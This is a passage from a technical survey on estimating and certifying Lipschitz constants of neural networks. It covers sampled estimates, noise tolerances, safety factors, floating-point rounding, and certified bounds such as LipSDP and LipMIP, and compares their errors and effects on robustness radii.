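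Extrapolation is useless in the running example, which is also piecewise linear, because the sample contains either the exact maximum or no information about it. With the steep part at its original width of 0.1, practically every batch of 1,024 gradients has a maximum of 10. At a width of 0.0001, about 49 of 500 batches have a maximum of 10 and the rest have a maximum of 1. At a width of 10⁻⁸, there is a 99.5 percent probability that none of the 512,000 gradients comes from the steep part, in which case every batch has a maximum of 1.

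Large networks can have far more regions. With 100 hidden units and 784 inputs, the formula allows about 10³⁰. The gradient norm can then take so many values that its distribution looks smooth throughout the sampled range, which would explain why most of CLEVER's fits passed the test. A reverse Weibull curve may describe the sampled maxima well, but its upper limit is extrapolated beyond the samples, and the gradient norms in the steepest few regions may be above or below that limit.

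### Later methods

The CLEVER experiments date from 2018, and their classifiers are small by current standards. Luo and colleagues still list extreme value theory among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants in their 2026 review, but much of the research since CLEVER has aimed at certified bounds that are tight enough to be useful. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* traces one line of this work to LipSDP, a 2019 method that uses limits on the slope of each activation function to bound the whole network's Lipschitz constant by convex optimization. LipSDP needs a great deal of computation for deep networks, so later versions split the calculation into a sequence of smaller problems.

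Later work also estimated the constant from samples when the function itself was unknown. Knuth and colleagues did this in a robot planner, again using a reverse Weibull fit. Chakrabarty and colleagues study a similar control problem without assuming one of the three families. They compute the ratio for every pair of data points, replace each ratio with a small smooth bump, and add up the bumps to get an estimated density. Their estimate of the constant is the highest ratio at which this density is still above a small threshold.

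They tested this on five one-variable functions, with 100 runs for each setting, and report that every estimate was above the true constant. For a function with constant 8.378, the average estimate was 8.969 from 100 points and 8.507 from 500. The estimates are too high largely because the smoothing spreads the density beyond the largest observed ratio. This spread is enough to reach the true constant when the sample already includes a slope close to the steepest, as it easily does with 500 points in one dimension. In the narrow version of the running example, 500 inputs miss the steep part 95 percent of the time. When they do, every ratio is exactly 1, and smoothing the ratios gives no reason to expect a slope of 10.

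## Tolerance terms and safety factors

Errors in the outputs can inflate the largest sensitivity ratio, as the example with noisy labels showed. If each recorded output can be wrong by up to e, the errors can raise the ratio for inputs x and y by up to 2e/‖x − y‖, which grows without limit as the inputs approach each other.

A model's own outputs can have the same problem. If a model rounds its reported probabilities to two decimal places, two inputs on either side of a rounding threshold get outputs that differ by 0.01, however close the inputs are. A language model that samples its words at random can even give two different answers to the same prompt.

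Using a high percentile of the ratios excludes those inflated by error, but it also excludes those that reflect real steepness. A tolerance term allows for the error separately, which lowers the estimate. A safety factor raises the estimate to guard against steep places that the sample missed.

### Subtracting the noise before dividing

The simplest tolerance term comes from Calliess (2018), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*. The method, LACKI for short, learns an unknown function from noisy measurements, for example to control the roll of a simulated fighter aircraft. It estimates the function's Lipschitz constant as

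L̂ = max (‖ỹᵢ − ỹⱼ‖ − λ) / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, over all pairs with xᵢ ≠ xⱼ,

or as zero if every numerator is negative. Here ỹᵢ is the recorded output at xᵢ, and λ is the allowance for noise.

If no output is wrong by more than e, the recorded output distance exceeds the true one by at most 2e. Subtracting λ = 2e therefore keeps the numerator at or below the true output distance, so each quotient is a lower bound on the true constant, as it would be without noise.

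In the running example, suppose that each output has an error between −0.05 and 0.05, so λ = 0.1. The true outputs at 0.9 and 1 differ by 1. If the two errors are equal, this pair gives an estimate of (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9. Depending on the errors, the estimate can be anything from 8 to 10. With equal errors, closer pairs give lower estimates. The pair 0.92 and 0.97 gives 8, and the pair 0.95 and 0.96 gives 0.

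The estimate reaches 10 only if the error is close to 0.05 at the upper point and close to −0.05 at the lower one. This explains the conditions under which *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves that the estimate converges to the true constant as the data grow. The errors must be independent and must come arbitrarily close to both of their limits with positive probability. The inputs must also eventually fill a bounded region without gaps.

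Calliess shows how much the choice of λ matters, using the function |cos(2πx)| + x with errors between −0.5 and 0.5. The test uses a Hölder condition, which replaces the input distance with a power of that distance, here the square root. The estimated constant was 128 with λ = 0 and 2.4 with the correct λ = 1. The true value on the interval from 0 to 1 is about 2.57, so the second estimate is slightly low, as the derivation requires.

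If λ is too small, output errors can still make the ratio very large for nearby points. With errors of up to 0.05 in each output, two outputs can differ by 0.1 from error alone, which exceeds λ = 0.09 by 0.01. If the inputs are 0.000001 apart, this gives a ratio of 10,000.

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so any fixed λ becomes too small as the number of inputs grows. In the earlier example of noisy labels, the errors are normal with standard deviation 0.01, so λ = 0.06 covers errors of up to three standard deviations in each label. With 1,000 uniform inputs, the median estimate is about 1.05, close to the true constant of 1. With 100,000 inputs, it is nearly 1,000, because the errors in a few very close pairs differ by more than λ.

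If λ is too large by an amount q, the estimate stays bounded but can remain below the true constant however much data is added. It approaches the largest value of (true output distance − q) divided by input distance. For the function with the narrow tent of height 0.05, exact outputs and λ = 0.1 give an estimate of about 0.9, although the true constant is 101. The excess also weakens the guarantee on predictions. LACKI predicts a new output by taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the estimated constant allows. At each recorded input, this midpoint is within λ/2 of the recorded output, which is within e of the truth. With λ = 2e + q, the guaranteed bound on the prediction error therefore approaches 2e + q/2 as the data fill the region.

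If a network's outputs are exact apart from rounding, λ should be no larger than needed to cover the rounding error. When outputs are rounded to two decimals, each is off by at most 0.005, so the difference between two outputs is off by at most 0.01, and λ = 0.01 is enough. The pair 0.9 and 1 then gives an estimate of 9.9.

With random decoding, the answers to one prompt may differ completely, so one can score each answer from 0 to 1 and average the scores over many runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray, the average of k runs is more than 0.05 from its long-run value with probability at most 2 exp(−0.005k). About 2,120 runs per prompt keep the averages for all of 1,000 prompts within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, which justifies λ = 0.1. The estimate then describes the expected score, not any single answer. Fixing the random seed takes fewer runs and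 makes the outputs repeatable, but they still jump where a small change in the probabilities switches the chosen word.

Regression can also handle noise, by averaging it out instead of subtracting its worst case. In the thesis *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, Huang (2023) points out that few existing estimators have convergence guarantees, and proposes an estimator that uses least squares on a partition of the input space. Huang proves that the number of samples this estimator needs grows at the best possible rate.

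### When the inputs are noisy too

Errors in the recorded inputs change the denominator. If each input is wrong by at most s, the true distance between two inputs is at most the recorded distance plus 2s. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* therefore extends the LACKI rule to

L̂ = max (‖ỹᵢ − ỹⱼ‖ − 2e) / (‖x̃ᵢ − x̃ⱼ‖ + 2s),

where x̃ᵢ is the recorded input. The numerator is now at most the true output distance and, for any two inputs, the denominator is at least the true input distance. In the running example, with e = 0.05 and s = 0.01, recorded inputs of 0.9 and 1 and recorded outputs that differ by 1 give 0.9/0.12 = 7.5.

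The enlarged denominator never falls below 2s, which also keeps the estimate from exploding. But e has to cover every source of output error. The paper studies systems with both random disturbances in their motion and measurement noise, yet its formula subtracts only the measurement noise. The derivation requires subtracting both, or the estimate can exceed the true constant.

A network's inputs are usually known exactly, because the tester supplies them. The correction for input error matters if the software changes the inputs before the network processes them, for instance by converting them to a 16-bit format, and the tester computes distances using the original values.

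### Allowing a fixed slack

One can also keep the tolerance in the final statement:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ + τ.

The number τ is the slack. For a given τ, the smallest L that satisfies the inequality on a sample is the LACKI estimate with λ = τ, but L is interpreted differently. In LACKI, the tolerance accounts for noise and is then dropped, so L describes the noise-free function. The slack form makes no assumption about why the tolerance is needed, so anyone who uses L has to use τ as well.

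For a given L, the smallest slack that covers every pair is the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ − L ‖x − y‖,

or zero if that is negative. In the running example with L between 1 and 10, each unit of distance in the steep part adds 10 − L to this difference, and each unit in the gentle part adds 1 − L, which is zero or negative. The worst pair therefore spans exactly the steep part, from 0.9 to 1, and the smallest slack is

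τ = 0.1 (10 − L).

Each row of this table gives a valid combination and the resulting limit on the output change at three distances.

| L | Smallest τ | Limit at distance 0.01 | Limit at distance 0.1 | Limit at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 0.72 | 0.748 | 1 | 3.52 |
| 5.5 | 0.45 | 0.505 | 1 | 5.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The true largest changes at these distances are 0.1, 1 and 1.9, so the limit with L = 10 is exact up to a distance of 0.1, and the limit with L = 1 is exact from there on. All the combinations hold at once, so one can report several and use whichever gives the lowest limit at the distance of interest. The second row uses the 95th percentile for random pairs. Applying that percentile to every pair requires a slack of 0.72, more than a third of the function's range.

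On held-out data, one can fit and check the two numbers as follows:

1. Split the inputs into a fitting set and a checking set, and form pairs within each.
2. For a range of values of L, compute the smallest τ that covers every fitting pair.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest value of Lr + τ, where r is the distance that matters for the application.
4. Count how many checking pairs violate the chosen bound.

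The fitted slack is usually too small, for the same reason that the largest sampled ratio is. Suppose the highest of 30 fitting inputs in the running example is 0.968, and at least one of the others is below 0.9. At L = 1 the fitted slack is then 9 × 0.068, or about 0.61, instead of 0.9. About 6 percent of new pairs violate this bound, so a check on 299 independent pairs would find about 18 violations. If the check had found none, we could say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of pairs violate the bound. Raising τ to cover the violations turns the checking pairs into fitting pairs, so the new bound must be checked on another fresh set.

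Skipping the separate check requires a larger fitting set. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* uses a formula from learning theory that gives 300 pairs for a violation rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is enough for the paper's estimate, which fits only L and sets τ to zero. With 300 independent pairs, choosing both L and τ by minimising Lr + τ can reduce the confidence to about 80 percent, and restoring it to 95 percent requires 473 pairs.

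### What the slack costs

The limit never falls below τ, however close the inputs are. For a classifier whose margin satisfies the slack form, the guaranteed radius becomes

(margin − τ) / L,

and there is no guaranteed radius at all if the margin is τ or less. In the running example, the margin of 0.5 at x = 1 gives the exact radius of 0.05 with L = 10 and no slack. With L = 5.5 and τ = 0.45 it shrinks to 0.009, and with L = 2.8 and τ = 0.72 it disappears. All three bounds are true, but a slack that hides real steepness makes the bound useless for small changes, which are the ones that matter most for robustness.

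Slack also builds up when a model runs repeatedly on its own output. After k steps, the total slack can be as large as

τ (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

For 20 steps this is about 57τ if L = 1.1 and about 9τ if L = 0.9.

The slack form is the right one for a function that is actually discontinuous. Goodfellow's staircase, which rounds inputs up to multiples of 1/255, has no finite Lipschitz constant, but it satisfies the slack form with L = 1 and τ = 1/255, about 0.004. The running example applied to the staircase's output satisfies it with L = 10 and τ = 0.04.

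For a single output, a function satisfies the slack form exactly when some function with Lipschitz constant at most L stays within τ/2 of it everywhere. In the running example with L = 1 and τ = 0.9, that nearby function is the line x + 0.45. It lies 0.45 above the original function for x up to 0.9 and 0.45 below it at x = 1. Calliess uses the same idea to extend LACKI to continuous functions that have no Lipschitz constant, treating the distance to a nearby Lipschitz function as extra noise.

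### Multiplying by a safety factor

Tolerance terms do not correct for steep regions that the sample missed. The traditional remedy, from global optimization, is to multiply the largest ratio by a safety factor, as in Strongin's formula.

Lera and Sergeyev (2013), in *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions*, explain why the field needs an overestimate. Piyavskii's method looks for the lowest value of a function of one variable. If the function has values z₁ and z₂ at the points x₁ and x₂, and its Lipschitz constant is at most L, then between those points it cannot fall below

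(z₁ + z₂)/2 − L (x₂ − x₁)/2.

The method next evaluates the function in the interval where this lower bound is smallest. If L is too small, the bound is too high, and the search may skip the interval that contains the true minimum.

When L is unknown, Lera and Sergeyev replace it with r max(ξ, H), where H is the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points, r is a "reliability parameter" above one, and ξ is a small positive number. Without ξ, the estimate would be zero whenever H is zero, however large r is. They prove that the search finds the global minimum if, from some step onwards, the estimate is at least as large as the true constant on the interval around the minimum, but this condition can't be checked from the data.

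They also describe a local version. For each interval, it calculates the steepest slope among the interval and its neighbours, and the steepest slope anywhere scaled down by the interval's relative width. It then multiplies the larger of the two by r. The estimate thus relies on global information for wide intervals and local information for narrow ones, so one steep place doesn't slow the search everywhere.

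The data cannot determine the safety factor, so its size is a matter of judgement, as with the factor of five in a study of GPT-2 described later. In the running example, a sample with no inputs above 0.9 requires a factor of 10, but the same sample would require a factor of 10,000 if the slope beyond 0.9 were 10,000.

A principled choice requires a restriction on the functions. Huang and colleagues consider adding a factor to the LACKI rule and conclude that the right size depends on the second derivatives of the unknown function. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* shows how a limit on those derivatives helps. If M limits the second derivatives and the unit cube has m cells per side, the paper's estimate from cell averages, L̄, satisfies

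L − 7M/m ≤ L̄ ≤ L.

Adding 7M/m to the estimate therefore gives a guaranteed upper bound, provided that the cell averages are exact. With M = 2 and m = 100, this margin is 0.14. Adding it is equivalent to multiplying the estimate by 1.14 if the estimate is 1 and by 2.4 if the estimate is 0.1, so no single safety factor is right for every function, even within this class.

A safety factor is easier to justify if it corrects a known underestimate. For a linear function of a 784-pixel image, the best of 10,000 random directions typically gives an estimate of about a seventh of the true constant, so multiplying by 7 roughly corrects it. The same factor can be too small for neural networks because they are not linear.

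Malherbe and Vayatis round the estimate up to the next value on a fixed grid, which acts as a variable safety factor. They note that a finer grid reduces the overshoot but slows convergence. In the running example, replacing the grid 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with powers of 1.1 lowers a valid estimate from 16 to 10.8, but raises the number of inputs needed for 95 percent confidence from 464 to 588.

### Adding a margin in bandit problems

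Bandit problems illustrate the effects of overestimating or underestimating the Lipschitz constant. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best one. If similar options have similar rewards, a Lipschitz constant lets the algorithm rule out options without trying each of them many times.

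In *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2021) simulated six options over 50,000 rounds. The best option had an average reward of 0.2005, and its neighbours, only 0.001 away, had 0.0005, so the true Lipschitz constant was 200. Regret grew only logarithmically for an algorithm that used the correct constant and for one that assumed no limit on it. With a constant of 0.1, regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm that kept updating the constant from its own data did even worse, because it had rarely tried the best option, so it underestimated the constant and then tried that option even less.

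An overestimate can still hurt performance when there are many options, because the algorithm then gains little from their similarity. Park and colleagues therefore estimate the constant from earlier, similar tasks. They compute the steepest observed slope in each task, take one of the highest, not necessarily the maximum, and add a margin.

The guarantee assumes that a known share of the earlier tasks have constants within a known distance of L, the upper limit on every task's constant. It also requires enough tasks and enough trials of every option. Suppose that L is 200 and the known distance is 5. The recommended margin is twice that distance, or 10. With enough trials, the chosen slope is between 190 and 205 with high probability, so adding the margin gives a final estimate between 200 and 215. The upper bound of 215 comes from the assumption about the earlier tasks. A tester with a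 single network and no comparable models has no information about such tasks.

### Bounding floating-point error separately

For rounding error inside a network, one can prove the tolerance term instead of fitting it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from the fact that a network on a real computer is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Increasing the constant therefore cannot absorb the error. Murray keeps the constant of the network in exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far the computed outputs can differ from the exact ones.

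The bound goes through the network layer by layer. If D is the largest possible deviation before a layer, the deviation after it is at most

αD + β.

Here α is roughly the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and β is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the size of the numbers. Repeating this step compounds the errors, just as it compounds slack. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the computer's format.

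To guarantee the decision within a radius ε of an input x, let m be the margin that the computer reports at x. The ideal margin at x is at least m − E₀, where E₀ bounds the rounding error there. Moving by up to ε lowers the ideal margin by at most Lε. Rounding at the new input can lower the reported margin by at most another E₁, where E₁ bounds the error anywhere within the radius. The decision is therefore safe if

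m − Lε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0

for every rival class. This is the slack form with τ = E₀ + E₁.

The running example shows why the extra term is necessary. Suppose a program adds 1,000,000 to the score f(x) and then subtracts it again, using 32-bit numbers. Near 1,000,000 these numbers are 1/16 apart, so the result is f(x) rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/16. At x = 1, the ideal radius against a rival score of 1.4 is 0.05. But at x = 0.9505, which is within that radius, the ideal score of 1.405 is rounded to 1.375 and falls below the rival score. With E₀ = E₁ = 1/32 and a reported margin of 0.475, the corrected condition guarantees only radii below 0.041, which are safe.

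Murray did much the same to real classifiers, by adding a large constant inside the network and cancelling it in the next layer. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. A formally verified program that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, a search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation produced 204 such failures on Fashion MNIST, which contains clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

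Without manipulation, the search found no failures among certified test images at the usual radii. Failures did exist at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 32-bit arithmetic, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 for 16-bit arithmetic. The rounding term is therefore usually negligible for ordinary 32-bit networks, but one cannot identify the exceptions from the Lipschitz constant, because adding constants does not change it.

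The corrected method rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error recovered most of the valid certificates lost there. This involves running the network on the same input in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, measuring the gap just before the final layer, and adding the much smaller proven error bound for the 64-bit run. The 64-bit run also rounds, so without that bound the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

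## How empirical estimates compare with certified bounds

The true Lipschitz constant lies between the largest sampled ratio and a certified upper bound. A percentile of the sampled ratios is also at or below the constant, but an extrapolated maximum, or the sampled maximum multiplied by a safety factor, can be above or below it.

The Lipschitz constant lies between the sampled maximum S and the certified bound C, so neither can be wrong by more than a factor of C/S. If S and C are equal, they give the constant exactly. In the running example, the pair 0.92 and 0.97 has a ratio of 10, and one of the certified methods below also gives 10, so no further search is necessary. For real networks, C/S can range from nearly 1 to about 10⁴⁰.

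### How to compute a certified bound

The simplest method multiplies one number per layer. A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches distances by at most its norm ‖W‖, a ReLU never stretches them, and the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. For a network with K layers,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖.

The running example is a two-layer ReLU network with hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, x − 0.9). The first layer passes x to both units with weight 1, so its norm is √2. The second layer adds their outputs with weights 1 and 9, so its norm is √82. The product of the norms is about 12.8, which is 28 percent above the true Lipschitz constant of 10. The excess comes from how the weights are scaled. Writing 9 max(0, x − 0.9) as 3 max(0, 3x − 2.7) doesn't change the network's output, but it gives both layers norm √10, so the product is exactly 10. Writing it as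 0.1 max(0, 90x − 81) raises the product to about 90.

The product must also include the constants of other activation functions. Luo and colleagues give 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A bound that assumes 1 for each of 12 GELU layers must be multiplied by 1.13¹², or about 4.3, to be valid. Luo and colleagues also prove a version for networks with skip connections, which sums the products over all paths from input to output. The running example has a direct path with constant 1 and a path through a ReLU with constant 9, so this version gives exactly 10.

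Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which treats all the layers together. It replaces each activation function with an inequality. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by u and its output by a, then a lies between 0 and u, so a(u − a) is never negative. In the running example, let x change by d, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two hidden units. The output f changes by a + 9b, and expanding the brackets confirms that

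100d² − (a + 9b)² = 20a(d − a) + 180b(d − b) + (10d − a − 9b)² + 18(a − b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so f changes by at most 10 times the change in x. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, to find multipliers such as 20 and 180 that prove the smallest possible bound. With one multiplier per hidden unit, LipSDP took 5 seconds to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handle deep networks by splitting them into blocks and multiplying the blocks' bounds.

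They also proposed a more accurate variant with extra multipliers for pairs of units, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample to its proof. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.9) has slope 1 between 0 and 0.9 and slope 0 elsewhere. The inputs to its two units always change equally, and the proof wrongly assumes that their outputs do too. The function would then be constant, so the variant accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound. The version with one multiplier per unit is valid.

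Bound propagation works layer by layer, computing an interval that contains every value a unit's input can take over a limited region. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive has slope 1, one whose input is always negative has slope 0, and any other unit has a slope from 0 to 1. Combining these slopes with the weights gives an interval for each derivative of the network. In the running example, the second unit has slope 0 throughout the region from 0 to 0.8, so the bound there is 1, which is exact.

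This is fast, but it treats the undecided slopes as independent. The function with the narrow tent, whose constant is 101, has the derivative

1 + 100s₁ − 200s₂ + 100s₃,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the slopes of the three units. If each slope can be anything from 0 to 1, the bound is 201. In fact the second unit is never on while the first is off. Splitting the region at 0.5005 and bounding each half separately uses this fact and gives exactly 101.

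Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact constant with a method called LipMIP. It gives each ReLU unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and expresses the network's output and gradient through linear inequalities in these variables. A mixed-integer solver, which handles optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers, then searches the combinations that inputs in the region can produce for the one with the largest gradient norm. A network with 60 hidden units has 2⁶⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸, but the solver can discard large groups of them at once. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting the variables take fractional values gives a looser bound, called LipLP, that is faster to compute.

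### Why no method is both tight and fast

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proves that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of choosing n numbers between 0 and 1 to maximize a convex quadratic function. The maximum occurs where every number is 0 or 1, but there are 2ⁿ such choices. This problem can be encoded in a network with one hidden unit per number, where the unit's slope represents the number, so a fast method for computing the Lipschitz constant would also solve the quadratic problem.

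This leaves open whether a fast method could come close. Jordan and Dimakis prove that none can guarantee it when input distance is the sum of the coordinate changes or the largest of them. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. Under it, no algorithm with polynomial running time can guarantee an answer within a factor of

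d^(1 − c)

for any constant c above zero, where d measures the size of the network's description. The guaranteed factor must therefore grow almost in proportion to d. The proof turns a graph into a network whose constant reveals the size of the graph's largest set of points with no two connected, a quantity that is itself very hard to approximate.

Both theorems concern the worst case. The running example is easy, and networks with few inputs are easier in general, because a grid search can cover the region. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* describes this as practical for up to about five inputs. But any method that is fast on every network must be very loose on some.

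### Errors measured against the exact constant

Because LipMIP gives the true Lipschitz constant, Jordan and Dimakis could measure the error of the other methods. They used two sets of small networks. Networks in the first set distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and have 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. For these, Jordan and Dimakis computed the constant over regions where no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Networks in the second set were trained on synthetic data, and have ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units. For these, they computed the constant over the whole unit cube. A positive error means that the estimate is too high.

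| Method | Kind of estimate | Error, digits | Seconds, digits | Error, synthetic | Seconds, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | 0.33 | −33% | 0.30 |
| CLEVER | Neither | −37% | 20.6 | +28% | 1.8 |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69.2 | 0 | 38.8 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | 0.23 | +362% | 0.03 |
| FastLip (bound propagation) | Upper bound | +63% | 0.002 | +388% | 0.001 |
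| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | 20.6 | +39% | 2.7 |
| SeqLip | Neither | +120% | 0.02 | +99% | 0.02 |
| Layer product | Upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 | +997% | under 0.001 |

SeqLip, from *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, refines the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants by considering each pair of neighbouring layers together. Its fast version uses a search that can miss the maximum, so its result may be too low to be a valid upper bound.

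The largest sampled gradient was too low by at least a third, even though these networks have only 60 or 70 hidden units. CLEVER, which estimates an upper limit from the maxima of many batches of gradients, was too low on one set and too high on the other, so no fixed correction factor could correct both.

The ranking of the upper bounds depends on the region. Bound propagation and LipLP gave tighter bounds than LipSDP on the digits, where the region is small and they can determine whether many units are on or off. Over the whole cube, they can determine this for only a few units, and LipSDP was far tighter.

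Some of the excess for LipSDP and the layer product arises because both use Euclidean distance and cover the whole input space, while the exact values are for a limited region. The layer product also includes a factor of √d, for d inputs, to convert it from Euclidean distance to the largest change in any input. This factor is exact only if the output is equally sensitive to every input. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the conversion alone would add about 25 percent.

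The digit results also qualify a claim by Fazlyab and colleagues, who report that LipSDP's bounds for other digit classifiers nearly equal the true Lipschitz constant. They base this on how close the bounds are to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. For ReLU networks, however, the true constant can be smaller than this norm. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. LipSDP can't give a bound below 2 for this network either, because its inequalities allow both units to be on at once.

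Jordan and Dimakis also tracked a network as it trained on synthetic data, and found that the absolute errors of the estimates grew during training. Using the exact values, they found that a penalty on the squared weights gave a higher Lipschitz constant than no penalty. This is surprising, since one would expect smaller weights to make a network flatter, and it is a reason not to judge a training method by weight size alone.

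### What the errors do to safe distances

Because a classifier's guaranteed distance is its margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, an estimate of the constant with relative error e gives 1/(1 + e) times the correct distance. For a margin of 0.5 and a true constant of 10, the correct distance is 0.05. A constant that is 42 percent too low gives 0.086, about 1.7 times as far, and one that is 213 percent too high gives 0.016, about a third. Applied to the errors above, the formula gives these multiples of the correct distance:

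| Method | Digits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | 1.72 | 1.49 |
| CLEVER | 1.59 | 0.78 |
| LipLP | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| FastLip | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| LipSDP | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| SeqLip | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Layer product | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Percentages make underestimates look smaller than they are. An estimate that is 42 percent too low is off by a factor of about 1.72, the same as one that is 72 percent too high, and no underestimate can exceed 100 percent.

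An overstated distance doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because the margin may fall more slowly than the constant allows and the decision may stay the same well beyond the guaranteed distance. For the digits, the region also limits the overstatement. Its constant holds only for pixel changes of up to 0.1, so a user who respects that limit will never claim a larger distance. If the correct distance were 0.08, the sampled gradient would give 0.138, but the limit would reduce the claim to 0.1, making it 25 percent too long instead of 72 percent.

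### How the gap grows with depth

The layer product becomes a much looser upper bound as networks get deeper. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* shows this with networks that have 20 units per layer and only two inputs, so a fine grid over the inputs gives nearly the true constant to compare the bound against.

| Layers | Largest value at data points | Grid search | Layer product | Product divided by grid value |
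|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 33 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 134 | 19 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 295 | 45 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 19,248 | 1,126 |

The estimate from data points was 5 to 41 percent below the grid value, and the gap did not grow steadily with depth. The layer product went from 5 times too high to more than 1,000 times too high.

The product is exact only if each layer's most-stretched output, after passing through the ReLU units, points in the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. The paper proves that if these directions are random, and each layer stretches one direction much more than the rest, each ReLU layer passes on only about 1/π of the stretch. A network with five linear layers has four ReLU layers between them, so under these assumptions the product is about π⁴, or nearly 100, times too high.

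With more inputs, a grid is no longer possible, and the true constant could be anywhere in a wide range. For a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the estimate from data points was 38 and the layer product was 4.5 million. Simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective, found a value of 108, so the estimate from data points was at least 65 percent too low for the whole input space. For AlexNet, the layer product was 36 million and the SeqLip estimate was 5.5 million. The paper does not establish whether the true constant is near these figures or far below them.

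Khromov and Singh made the same comparison on larger networks. For ResNet-50, the largest Jacobian norm on 200,000 ImageNet photographs and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was around 10²⁷ even before training. With a bound of that size, a margin of 10 guarantees an unchanged prediction only within a distance of about 10⁻²⁶, far less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit pixel values.

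The lower bound takes a lot of compute at this scale. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing one for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take almost as much compute as training the network, so they used a subset.

The layer product, an upper bound, can also understate how much the largest Jacobian norm grows during training. In Khromov and Singh's digit network with hidden layers of 256 units, the product grew 66-fold, about as much as the norm. With 65,536 units, the product grew only 10-fold while the norm grew 40-fold.

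### Different regions

Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is much closer than the layer product to their "effective" constant. Their evidence supports this. In their two-dimensional example, the layer product was 389.1, while the dense search gave 144.2. But a gap of 40 orders of magnitude between the two bounds does not measure how loose the upper bound is, because they cover different sets of inputs. The layer product holds for every possible input, including images of pure noise and pixel values that no camera produces.

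Let L_all be the true constant over the whole input space and L_data the true constant near the data. The gap then has three parts:

C/S = (C / L_all) × (L_all / L_data) × (L_data / S).

The first factor is the looseness of the certified bound, the second is the difference between the regions, and the third is the shortfall of the sample. Suppose all the data in the running example lie below 0.9. The sampled maximum is then 1 and the layer product is 12.8. The bound is loose by a factor of 1.28, the difference between the regions contributes a factor of 10, and the sample has no shortfall. Most of the gap would therefore remain even with a perfect certified method. To judge the sampled estimate, a tester should compare it with a certified bound for the same region.

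For ResNet-50, nobody knows how much of the gap between the empirical estimate and the certified bound is due to looseness in the bound. Results on small networks suggest that much of it is, since looseness grows quickly with depth, but the network could also be far steeper on some strange input than on any photograph.

### Certified bounds for small regions in 2025 and 2026

To bound the constant over a ball around one input, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* builds on LipSDP but handles one layer at a time:

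1. Bound how fast each unit's input can change as the network's input changes.
2. Multiply this by the radius of the ball to get an interval around the unit's value at the centre.
3. Use the interval to narrow the range of slopes the unit can have.
4. Solve a small semidefinite program for the layer, and pass the result to the next layer as a matrix.

The running time grows only linearly with depth. In a small enough ball, no ReLU unit can switch between active and inactive, so the network is linear there and its Lipschitz constant equals the gradient norm at the centre.

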